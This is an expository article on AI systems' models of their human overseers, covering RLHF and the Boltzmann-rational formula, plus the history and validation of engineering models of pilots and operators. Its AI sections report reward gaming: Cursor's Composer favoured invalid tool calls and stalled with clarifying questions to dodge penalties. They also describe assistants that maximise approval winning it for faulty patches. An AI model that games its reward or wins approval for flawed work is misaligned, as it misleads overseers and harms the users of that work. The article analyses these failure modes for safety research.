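# Risks from AI systems' models of their human overseers

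## What it means for a machine to model its overseer

In AI safety research, a human model is any representation of people's behavior, beliefs, desires or judgment that an AI system acts on. The person represented is often the system's overseer, someone who supervises, approves, corrects or grades what the system does. A human model can be a single assumption, such as that people answer at random one time in ten, or everything a language model has learned about human readers from its training text. Errors in a human model matter because the system relies partly on it to choose actions, and because the overseer is usually the person who has to notice when those actions go wrong.

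Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that makes an online shop print the wrong date on invoices for customers abroad. The assistant writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a human reviewer approves or rejects it. Companies log huge numbers of such decisions and train on them. For example, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025.

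### What the reviewer wants, does and believes

The reviewer wants every invoice to have the right date, including in cases nobody thought to mention, such as an order placed on the night the clocks change. *The Verification Horizon*, by the developers of the Qwen language models (Qwen Team, 2026), argues that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Any test or scoring rule for a coding assistant is therefore a stand-in for what its user intends.

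A system can predict what a reviewer will do while knowing almost nothing about what the reviewer wants. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used 66,329 logged interactions from a large technology company to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether a particular developer will accept it. Their small neural network was right 92% of the time on a dataset balanced between acceptances and rejections. The strongest predictors included the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. Neither describes the suggested code, although the editor version partly indicates which version of the language model wrote it.

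A system may also model what the reviewer will believe and approve. The reviewer sees the tests pass, concludes that the invoices are fixed and clicks "approve", but the conclusion may be false. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the safety of advanced AI, separates people's actual preferences, which are what they want on reflection, from the procedures by which they evaluate things, such as approving what looks good with limited information and time. According to the essay, human models capture the evaluation procedures. A person's wants, beliefs and behaviour can also diverge at the same time. For example, a reviewer may want correct invoices, believe that the patch is risky, and approve it anyway because the release is due.

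### Explicit and implicit human models

An explicit human model is one that its designers wrote down, as an equation, a program or a stated assumption. GitHub's assistant Copilot appears to have contained one. Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Parth Thakkar found a filter inside Copilot in 2022. The filter was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the characters just before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. GitHub has not published what the score predicts, and the Cursor engineers' best guess is that it predicts how likely the programmer is to accept the suggestion. Even so, anyone who has the formula can inspect the weight on each input and check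 the score against what programmers did.

An implicit human model is one that training left in a system, or that a design presupposes, without anyone writing it down. Cursor's autocomplete is an example. Its engineers illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. To maximise this reward, a system has to distinguish suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance from the rest, yet no line of its code computes that chance. Jackson and colleagues presume that the network contains such an estimate, "but we leave that up to the optimizer". The retrained model, whose actual reward was more complicated, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Something in the network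 evidently tracks acceptance, but these figures don't show which features of the programmer or the code it relies on.

### The loop, and where errors enter it

A system that learns from its overseer repeats a loop in which it observes the person, infers something, acts, and receives a correction or reward that changes how it acts next time. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a loop running on live users of Cursor's coding agent, Composer. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the result on test suites and releases it. Cursor trains on real users partly because simulated users introduce errors: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

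Errors can begin with observation. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar loop, has the editor report a rejection whenever the user does not press the Tab key within ten seconds. A programmer who is still reading or has picked up the phone is therefore recorded as rejecting the code. *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a 2023 study of Copilot, shows how much such gaps can matter. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time, choosing from twelve states that ordinary logs don't record. A model predicted whether a programmer it had not trained on would accept a suggestion with 61.9% accuracy without the labels and 83.6% with them.

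The next step is inference, which requires the system to assume which alternatives the person had. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that these alternatives are often unobserved, so a designer may get them wrong. If the reviewer's only other option was to write the fix by hand late in the day, approval is weak evidence that the patch is good. The paper also cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it. The system could therefore interpret a rejection as "bad" when the person meant "worse than usual".

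The system favours actions that its estimate rates highly, including those rated highly by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, treats this as the central concern about learned rewards, because an estimate may fit the existing data well and still be unreliable in exactly the region that optimisation leads to.

The last step turns the person's response into a number. Composer's engineers report two errors in this step, both in how the reward was calculated rather than in anyone's judgment of what users like. First, they had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A discarded attempt earned no penalty, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Second, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. Composer could not be penalised for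 code it did not write, so it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to succeed with live users, because people with work to do are less likely to accept flawed work that would pass a benchmark. That seems right for failures that users can see. But if a patch to invoicing software fails only when the clocks change, users will have no reason to complain for months.

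### The Boltzmann-rational formula

To get from choices back to wants, a system needs an equation that connects them. The usual one is

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, r(a) is how much a is worth to them, and the sum runs over every option b. β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best one. Someone who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other names for the formula, including the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, the Bradley-Terry model.

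Suppose the reviewer compares two patches that they value at 2 and 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the reviewer picks the better patch with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. With β = 3, the probability is 0.95. Patches valued at 102 and 101 would give the same results, because only the difference matters. Since β multiplies that difference, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a reviewer is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

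Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the modest premise that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of all the probability distributions that fit this premise, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β. The formula therefore reflects ignorance about people more than knowledge of their psychology. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) called it "completely wrong" as a description of people, though useful, and warned that even small errors in a human model can ruin the reward that a system learns.

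Reward inference uses the formula in reverse, working out what people want from what they do. Suppose the system considers the reviewer equally likely to value short patches one unit more than long ones or one unit less, and the reviewer picks the short patch. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "prefers short" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if the system assumes β = 1, and to 0.95 if it assumes β = 3. The system draws a stronger conclusion from the same choice when it assumes the reviewer is more reliable.

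The formula covers more than explicit comparisons once a designer specifies the options. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as choosing "the robot stays where it is" over "the robot carries on". Rejecting a patch is likewise choosing the old code over the changed code.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds this formula into the training of language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model that can respond to questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The second step uses the formula. The reward model is a network that scores each answer, and the formula (with β set to 1) converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers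 one of them. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the recorded preference. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the patch that the reviewer chose one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that patch one point below. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network can score answers that no person has compared.

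Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learning from human preferences could train deep neural networks on complex tasks. A person they called a "human overseer" watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They also assumed a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This caps the predicted chance of a correct answer at 95%. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the fitted reward captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, that sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies went on endlessly.

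RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses rewards from automatic checks on answers. RLHF leaves a system with both kinds of model of humans: the Bradley-Terry equation, which anyone can read, and whatever the finished network has learned about what graders like.

### Two different failures

One failure occurs when the assistant's model of the person is wrong. For example, the assistant might treat a slow reader as a dissatisfied one, or assume a β that is too high, and so act on preferences the reviewer does not have. Better observation and better assumptions help, but more data of the same kind may not. If the assumed form of the model does not match how people choose, logging more clicks does not correct the mismatch.

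In the other case, the system models the person accurately but uses the model for the wrong objective. Mozannar and colleagues show how easily a sensible project can move toward this problem. They cared about how much time a code suggestion saves the programmer. To estimate that, they needed to know how long people spend checking suggestions, but their best predictor explained only 13% of the variation. Whether programmers would accept a suggestion was far easier to predict, so they used that instead. It worked well for deciding when not to show a suggestion. In a test on past data, they could hide a quarter of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those.

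They then used predicted acceptance to decide which suggestion to show. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the acceptance model pick the fragment most likely to be accepted. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the chosen fragment lay within the first fifth of the full answer on more than 60 problems, and on at least 40 it was a single token. If each line has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others, the first line alone is right 90% of the time and a whole seven-line answer 48% of the time, so maximising acceptance favours short fragments. The acceptance model had trained only on suggestions that Copilot chose to show, so some of its preference for fragments may be error, but even a perfect predictor would favour them for the same reason.

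The two failures need opposite treatment. Better knowledge of the reviewer corrects a misreading, but it makes an assistant that maximises approval better at winning approval for patches whose faults the reviewer will miss. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space" and calls for more work on systems that do without human models.

One failure can also produce the other. A company that treats every approval as proof that the reviewer got what they wanted has a wrong model of its reviewers. If it trains an assistant on that assumption, approval becomes the assistant's objective, and a capable assistant may learn to predict approval very accurately. Nobody can tell from the approval rate which failure is present, or whether either is. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would change if the system's model of the reviewer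 became perfect. The slow reader would get better suggestions, but the shop would still send out wrong invoices when the clocks change, because the reviewer would still approve the patch.

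## How engineers model human operators

Engineers began modeling people with equations during World War II because they could not tell whether a gun turret would follow its target steadily without knowing how the person aiming it would respond. In this research, an operator is anyone who controls or monitors a machine, such as a pilot. Explicit models of operators belong to two main families. Control-theoretic models calculate, moment by moment, how the operator moves a stick or wheel in response to what they see, and predict whether person and machine together will be stable and accurate. Cognitive simulations are programs that imitate looking, remembering, choosing and acting, and predict how long a task will take and how much workload it places on the person.

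People adjust to whatever they are controlling, which at first seemed to rule out mathematical models of their behavior. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes two British researchers who thought before the war that the mathematics was "almost impossible", because a pilot who changed aircraft would also change methods. McRuer's crossover model made this adjustment predictable.

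### The crossover model

The experiments behind the model use a task that engineers call compensatory tracking. A line moves unpredictably on a screen, and the operator uses a stick to hold it on a fixed mark. The screen shows only the error, the gap between where the machine is and where it should be, so the operator can only react.

McRuer and Krendel describe what a highly trained operator does with different machines. When the stick sets the machine's speed, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes, the operator's movements are a scaled copy of the error, delayed by a fraction of a second. When the stick sets acceleration, the operator responds to how fast the error is changing, and so acts before the error has grown. But if we multiply the operator's response by the machine's, the result has nearly the same form in both cases:

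Hp(jω) Hc(jω) = (ωc / jω) exp(−jω τe)

We can treat any irregular movement of the line as a sum of sine waves. ω is the frequency of one wave in radians per second, where 2π radians make a full cycle. Hp describes how the person changes the size and timing of that wave between eye and hand, and Hc describes how the machine changes them between stick and output. j is the square root of −1, used so that one complex number can represent both changes. τe is the effective delay in seconds, including reaction time and the lag of nerves and muscles. ωc is the crossover frequency, at which a wave passes through person and machine with its size unchanged. The machine follows its target closely at frequencies well below ωc, but the corrections are too weak to matter at frequencies well above it.

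The central finding is that people adapt so that person and machine together behave nearly the same whatever the machine. Dividing the formula by Hc gives the person's response, Hp, to a particular machine. If the stick sets speed, Hc = K/jω, where K is the machine's sensitivity, so Hp = (ωc/K) exp(−jω τe). This is the scaled and delayed copy that McRuer and Krendel observed. If the stick sets acceleration, Hc = K/(jω)², and Hp gains a factor of jω, which represents a rate of change in this notation.

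The formula is an approximation that works best near the crossover frequency, and its two numbers depend on the task. McRuer and Krendel give typical values of 4.75 radians per second and 0.18 seconds when the stick sets speed, and 3.25 and 0.33 when it sets acceleration. Operators respond more slowly when they have to anticipate the error. Some of the operator's movement also has no consistent relation to the error. Engineers call this part the remnant and usually treat it as noise.

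The model also implies that if the target moves at frequencies up to ωi, the mean squared error is roughly (1/3)(ωi/ωc)² times the target's mean square. With ωi = 1 and ωc = 4, this is about 2%, so a typical error is about 14% of the target's typical movement.

### How a small error about the person makes a design unsafe

A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the machine the wrong way. If this happens at the crossover frequency, where the correction is as large as the error, the oscillation sustains itself. Half a cycle is π radians. The factor 1/jω uses up π/2 of it, and the delay uses up another ωcτe. What remains is the phase margin:

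phase margin = π/2 − ωc τe

At a crossover frequency ωc of 4 radians per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves a phase margin of 0.77 radians, or about 44 degrees. A delay of 0.3 seconds leaves about 21 degrees, and oscillations take longer to die away. Beyond about 0.39 seconds, the phase margin is negative and oscillations grow.

Suppose a designer measures a reaction time of 0.2 seconds in rested test pilots and uses the correct equation to tune an aircraft's controls for that delay. A tired pilot then takes 0.3 seconds, and a new display adds another 0.1 seconds. The machine's delays count as much as the pilot's, so the total is 0.4 seconds and the aircraft oscillates out of control.

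Pilots can often compensate for such a design by responding more gently, which lowers ωc. To restore the 44-degree margin at a delay of 0.3 seconds, they would have to reduce ωc from 4 to about 2.7, and by the accuracy rule their typical error would grow by half. They have less room to do this when the aircraft is itself unstable and needs firm correction. Published delays are also a poor guide to how pilots respond when they are not at their best. McRuer and Krendel point out that their figures come from well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention, and represent the best performance a designer can expect.

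### The optimal control model

In the late 1960s, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison modeled human operators by specifying an operator's goal and limitations, then calculating the best that such a person could do. Baron (1979) states the underlying assumption in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*. He writes that well-trained, well-motivated operators act nearly optimally, given their limits and their understanding of the task.

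A designer who uses the model has to supply equations for the machine, a description of the disturbances acting on it, a list of what the operator can perceive, and a criterion for good performance. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, give the usual criterion. With a single displayed error, it amounts to minimising the average of

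q e² + g u̇²

where e is the error, u̇ is how fast the operator moves the control, and q and g are weights. A large g describes someone who avoids abrupt movements.

The model then calculates how a signal passes from the display to the hand. It adds random observation noise to the displayed values, with more noise for displays that get less of the operator's attention, and then adds a delay. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy readings with a model of the machine, estimates the machine's state at the time of the reading, and a predictor brings that estimate up to the present. Feedback gains, which are weights on each part of the estimate, convert it into the movement that best serves the criterion. Finally, the model adds motor noise and smooths the movement, because hands are not perfectly precise and take time to move.

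Unlike the crossover model, this one explicitly estimates what the operator believes about the machine, which makes it useful for modeling people who monitor a machine rather than steer it. Baron describes how researchers kept the noise, delay and estimator but replaced the feedback gains with a decision rule, so that the model predicted when someone would notice a fault. Gai and Curry applied this version to pilots monitoring an automatic landing approach, which is closer to an overseer's job than tracking a line with a control stick.

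The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because the same behavior can have more than one explanation. Baron notes that the smoothing at the end may represent a physical limit of nerves and muscles or a restriction that operators impose on themselves. Sluggish movement could therefore reflect either ability or preference. Similarly, choices alone cannot distinguish a careful reviewer with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Baron also concedes that there is no guarantee that operators pursue the theorist's criterion rather than their own.

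Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, conclude that optimal control models have too many parameters for experiments to validate them. Scibilia and colleagues note that the model doesn't fit data much better than older ones, and they also take this as a sign that it has too many parameters. Baron's best counterargument is that the numbers describing human limitations hardly change from one task to another, and that the model matched trained operators closely when it used them. This stability makes the model more useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the model's parts correspond to anything in the operator, since another combination of noise, delay and preference might produce the same movements.

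### Cognitive simulations

Control room operators mostly read procedures, compare values, remember instructions and decide what to do next, with little steering. *Integrative Architectures for Modeling the Individual Combatant*, part of a 1990s review by the US National Research Council, describes several programs that simulate this kind of work.

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought) stores facts as small records called chunks, and skills as production rules of the form "if this is the goal and memory contains that fact, do this". On each cycle, the program compares the rules with the current goal and memory, and at most one rule fires. That rule may retrieve a fact, set a subgoal or start an action. Other modules simulate vision, hearing, speech and hand movements. The modeller writes the initial facts and rules by hand, and the program outputs a step-by-step record of which rules fired and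 what they changed.

When several rules apply, ACT-R selects one by its utility. In a simple version, utility is the chance that the rule leads to the goal times the value of the goal, minus the cost of reaching it. Suppose an operator can trust an alarm panel, with an 80% chance of a correct diagnosis at a cost of 0.5, or read the gauges, with a 90% chance at a cost of 2. If a correct diagnosis is worth 10, the panel scores 7.5 and the gauges 7, so the simulated operator trusts the panel. If it is worth 20, the panel scores 15.5 and the gauges 16, so the operator reads the gauges. The operator looks more careful in the second case, although only the stakes have changed.

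In *ATIM*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use ideas from ACT-R to predict how long people take to find and check values on the screens of a simulated nuclear control room. Timing matters because even the right action may come too late to stop an accident. Their model adds up the time for visual search, thought, hand movement and interaction with the interface. It estimates these times from features of the screen, such as how many items compete with the target and how many labels resemble one another. Xiao and colleagues fitted separate parameters for students and experienced operators. On held-out data, the predictions were off by 3.17 seconds on average and correlated with the actual times at 0.66. They kept only successful trials and removed extreme times, so a designer can learn little from the model about an operator who gets confused, which may be the case that matters most.

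MIDAS (Man Machine Integrated Design and Analysis System) places a simulated operator in a simulated cockpit to test a design before anyone builds it. The program calculates where the operator is looking. The operator takes in an instrument's details only after looking straight at it, in focus and with attention, for at least 200 milliseconds. What the operator perceives updates its beliefs about the flight, which can be false. A scheduler then fits tasks to the operator's available capacity to see, hear, think and move, and the operator may forget a task after an interruption. MIDAS can therefore represent a pilot who acts sensibly on false beliefs, like the code reviewer who sees the tests pass and concludes that the invoices are right.

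Task-network models are simpler. With the commercial tool Micro Saint, a modeller draws a job as a network of tasks and gives each one a range of completion times, a workload, starting conditions and rules for what comes next. The program draws times at random from those ranges and calculates how long the job took, how accurate it was and how busy the operator became. Suppose detecting a fault takes 3 seconds on average, each diagnosis takes 10 and the repair takes 2. If one diagnosis in ten fails and has to be repeated, the average total is 3 + 10/0.9 + 2, or about 16 seconds. If three in ten fail, it is about 19. The modeller has to supply all the psychology, and may take the effect of stress or poor training from experiments or from experts' estimates.

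These programs are weakest on mistakes that nobody anticipated. In the original MIDAS, modellers had to program many operator errors explicitly. In Micro Saint, an error is typically a branch in the network with a probability attached. The Human Operator Simulator, a related program, models an operator who makes no errors. A designer can use these programs to simulate what happens if an overseer misses a warning, but has to think of that possibility first.

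### What the tracking models leave out

Mulder and colleagues, who build control-theoretic models themselves, write that the field can "model only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". The exception is a well-trained person doing compensatory tracking with a single error to correct. They argue that this is the only task with accepted models that predict how people adapt to new settings.

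Most real tasks let people look ahead. Mulder and colleagues describe experiments in which operators who could see a target's upcoming path responded mainly to a point typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, and sometimes to a nearer point as well. People also learn patterns. In another experiment, they followed a target distinctly better when its motion combined harmonically related sine waves than when it lacked that regularity, although a linear model predicted equal performance.

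The standard models also assume that a person's behaviour does not change over time. Mulder and colleagues object that the ability to adapt is often the only reason for keeping a person in the loop. Fitting one fixed response to a long recording also hides violations of this assumption, because it averages out any changes in the person's behaviour, however large. Because the model is misspecified, a longer recording only makes the average more precise.

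Mulder and colleagues studied such changes by altering the machine partway through a run, so that the stick went from roughly setting speed to roughly setting acceleration. The operator began to respond less to the size of the error and more to its rate of change, as the crossover model implies. But the adjustment lagged behind the theoretical best and varied considerably across three runs. The operator's behaviour also sometimes changed when the machine had not.

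Researchers have since worked on tracking these changes as they happen. Popovici, Zaal and Pool, in *Dual Extended Kalman Filter for the Identification of Time-Varying Human Manual Control Behavior*, modelled the operator's parameters as drifting at random and repeatedly updated their estimates. *UKF-based Identification of Time-Varying Manual Control Behaviour* (2019) used a related filter and found that people adapt unpredictably even in conditions that experimenters had considered constant. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) instead built adaptation into the simulated pilot, which keeps the combined behaviour of pilot and machine close to the crossover form when the machine's behaviour is uncertain.

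Measuring how a person controls a machine is still an open problem. *Time-Varying Human Operator Identification With Box-Jenkins Models* (Ortiz Moya, Pool and colleagues, 2025) reports that an established technique gives persistently biased estimates of the parameters for nerves and muscles, and proposes a replacement. *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series* (Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to detect a change in a person's control behavior while they are still at the controls. Fixed models also remain in use. *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (Bonner and Kirchner, 2026) looks for the single model that best describes several trials of positioning a simulated quadcopter.

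*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) simulates a controller that infers an operator's traits and chooses settings to suit them. The results suggest that such a controller can lose most of its benefit if its model assumes those traits never change. With an accurate model of 200 synthetic operators, the controller achieved a benefit of 0.92 over fixed settings. When the operators changed after 60 seconds, the benefit fell to 0.06 for a controller whose model treated traits as permanent, but stayed at 0.91 or more for controllers whose models allowed for gradual drift. The simulation tested only a single abrupt change, so it does not show how well allowing for drift would work with real operators, who learn, tire and lose concentration at the same time.

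## Testing operator models against human data and individual differences

Engineers can usually adjust an operator model until it matches a recording of human behavior, so a match alone is weak evidence of what people will do later or with a different machine. Engineers therefore separate calibration, which adjusts a model to known data, from validation, which compares its predictions with data not used in the adjustment.

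*A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety* (Leiden and Best, 2005) describes how operator models are usually tested. The modeller simulates a baseline condition, such as landing with standard cockpit displays, compares the output with what pilots did, and adjusts the model until the difference is acceptable. The modeller then runs the finished model on another condition and compares its predictions with data not used in those adjustments. If the predictions are close enough, engineers may rely on the model within certain bounds, such as one phase of flight or one kind of weather. Deciding what counts as close enough and where to set the bounds takes judgment.

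In cross-validation, a modeller splits one dataset in two, builds the model on one part and tests it on the other. This catches overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the accidents of one dataset along with its regularities. But both parts come from the same circumstances, so the test doesn't show whether the model works in others. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, consider it a much more stringent test to predict behavior under new conditions before seeing any data from them. A model of code reviewers might predict last month's held-out approvals very well, then fail when a new assistant starts sending patches three times as long.

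The usual measure of agreement is R², the share of the variation in the human data that the predictions account for. When modellers calculate it as a squared correlation, it can be high even if the predicted amounts are wrong. Suppose a model predicts that pilots divide their time 20%, 30% and 50% among three displays, and they actually spend 4%, 26% and 70%. R² is still 100%, because the actual percentages rise in a straight line with the predicted ones. Campbell and Bolton pass on a recommendation to report a second statistic that measures the size of the errors. They also warn against using ordinary significance tests, which are designed to detect differences, to show that a model and people are alike. With only a few people in the sample, such a test could easily fail to detect a poor model's errors.

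Expert opinion is even weaker evidence, though it can help locate faults. Campbell and Bolton advise modellers to question several experts separately, including some who did not help build the model.

### How much a good fit proves

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that psychologists were wrong to believe theories with adjustable parameters just because they fit data closely. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how much the data vary, and how likely other results were.

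A model's good fit to human data can be worthless as evidence for three reasons. A model with a separate adjustable weight for every display can reproduce any division of a pilot's attention, so it would fit perfectly whatever the pilot did. If pilots vary so much that the data are compatible with anything from 10% to 50%, the data barely test a prediction of 30%. And if a model correctly predicts that pilots look outside more once the runway appears, that is only weak evidence for the model, because almost any rival would predict the same. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out which results a theory rules out, checking how firmly the data agree with those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory.

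Roberts and Pashler also claimed that, historically, no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that these three showed good practice, because anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory. Kepler's laws, for instance, allow a planet only an elliptical orbit. They considered the three psychological examples flawed. This defence comes close to making the historical claim true by definition, since any fit that led to progress can be reclassified as one that might have failed. However, their advice about testing doesn't depend on the historical claim.

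Later work tried to measure how easily a model fits data. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung point out that human data contain noise from imprecise instruments, differences between participants and changes in each person's performance, so the model that fits best may be the one that is best at copying noise. They favor judging models by how well they generalize. Campbell and Bolton report that Pitt, Myung and Zhang compared four ways of correcting a fit for a model's complexity and found that minimum description length was the least likely to favor an unnecessarily powerful model.

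Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe "fitting propensity", a model's tendency to fit many possible patterns of data. It depends on the form of the model's equations as well as the number of parameters. A straight line and a sine wave can each have two adjustable parameters, but the line fits only data that lie roughly in a line, while a wave that oscillates fast enough can pass close to almost any scatter of points. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that there is still substantial debate about whether cognitive theories generalize and whether data constrain them adequately.

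### NASA's comparison of five modeling teams

Between 2001 and 2004, NASA had five teams model the same airline pilots using tools the teams chose themselves. Leiden and Best then compared the results. Their employer, Micro Analysis & Design, was also part of one of the teams.

The main task was a 12-minute instrument approach to Santa Barbara airport in a simulator. On some flights the cockpit had a synthetic vision display, which draws the terrain in three dimensions regardless of visibility. It also repeats information from the standard displays, such as speed and altitude. NASA wanted to know how pilots would divide their attention, and eye trackers recorded where they looked.

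A team from Rice University and the University of Illinois modelled a pilot using ACT-R, which simulates thought as a sequence of rules. The simulated pilot ran three monitoring loops, for flying the aircraft, navigating, and checking its systems. The team adjusted how often each loop ran relative to the others until the model matched one segment of one flight with the new display. R² was 98%, which is not very surprising because the team could adjust two ratios to match a handful of percentages. They then kept the parameters fixed and predicted three other segments. The predictions were good for the same part of the approach without the new display (R² of 93%) and for the opening segment without it (85%), but weaker for the opening segment with it (68%).

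The same model was less accurate at predicting how often pilots looked from one particular display to another. R² ranged from 42% to 79%, and was only 69% in the segment that the team had used for calibration, where the model's shares of attention matched the pilots' almost perfectly. A simulated pilot can therefore give each instrument about the right amount of attention while shifting between them differently from real pilots. This matters to a designer who needs to know whether the pilot will check the altitude before or after acting on it.

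Air MIDAS, a version of the MIDAS cockpit simulation, took its basic scanning pattern from the same pilots' eye-tracking data, so testing it against those pilots is partly circular. Even so, R² ranged from 77% on an ordinary landing with the new display to 31% on a flight where the crew had to switch late to a parallel runway. A scanning pattern copied from past flights probably fits best when nothing unusual happens.

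The team from Micro Analysis & Design and Carnegie Mellon University had their ACT-R pilot model learn where to look. Looking at a display item counted as a success if the information had changed, and as a greater success if it led the model to act. Leiden and Best think this approach is useful because the model can make predictions for a cockpit that nobody has flown yet. The model's fit to the data from three pilots had an R² of 69%, 82% and 86% individually, and 85% combined.

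A fourth model, A-SA, calculated the chance of looking at a display from how conspicuous and valuable its information was, how often it changed, and how much effort looking took. R² was between 36% and 64% on NASA's data, and between 70% and 86% on a richer dataset from the University of Illinois. How well a model appears to fit can evidently depend a great deal on the test data. The fifth team, which used a tool called D-OMAR, provided no fit statistic.

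These figures are not a basis for ranking the five tools, because some teams counted glances while others measured time, they tested different parts of the flight, and they had used the pilots' data to different extents before the test. The comparison data came from only three pilots. Leiden and Best warn that all three might perform above average, or all three below, which would make a sound model look wrong. If each pilot is equally likely to be above or below the typical value, the chance that all three fall on the same side is 1 in 4.

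Pilots' mistakes were harder to predict than their glances. In an earlier NASA study of taxiing at a simulated Chicago O'Hare airport, crews made 12 major errors in 54 trials. The Rice and Illinois team modelled a pilot who chooses a rule of thumb based on the time left before an intersection. With 4.2 seconds left, the simulated pilot was about equally likely to turn toward the gate, which is right 81% of the time, or in the direction that most reduces the remaining distance, which is right about 93% of the time. This gave the simulated pilot about a 13% chance of a wrong turn. Routine procedures catch most ordinary slips, so a modeller also has to specify the unusual circumstances in which one gets through. Leiden and Best say that modellers often have only crude estimates of how frequently those circumstances arise.

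### AMBR and the test on new cases

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's AMBR project (Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation) had several teams model the same task, a simplified form of air traffic control. In *Modeling Individual Difference Factors in a Complex Task Environment*, Rehling, Demiral and colleagues report that participants managed a central zone of airspace and passed aircraft to and from four neighboring zones, using two commands for each transfer. An aircraft that reached a border without a completed transfer stopped and turned red, which counted as an error. Participants also had to judge whether an aircraft asking to change speed would catch up with another. They learned the rules within minutes, so the task is a better test of how people handle several demands at once than of how professional controllers work.

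The first round tested multitasking. Gluck and Young (2001), in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, report that the competing models used four architectures, or general-purpose programs for simulating people: ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar. All four reproduced the trends and averages in the human data, although they implemented multitasking differently. As Roberts and Pashler would expect, it was therefore impossible to tell from the good fits which account of multitasking was right. Under the project's standard procedure, described by Gluck, Pew and Young in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, teams received human data before building their models, so a close match was partly due to calibration.

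In a later experiment, participants had to learn from feedback which requests to change altitude to accept and which to reject. The right answer could depend on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the level of turbulence, each of which had two possible values. For some participants, a single property decided the answer, and for others it did so with exceptions. The rest had no rule and had to memorize the answers for all eight combinations. Participants also had 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to hand over in each ten-minute session. According to another report by Gluck and Pew, *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, 90 people and four models took part, with ten people for each pairing of rule and workload.

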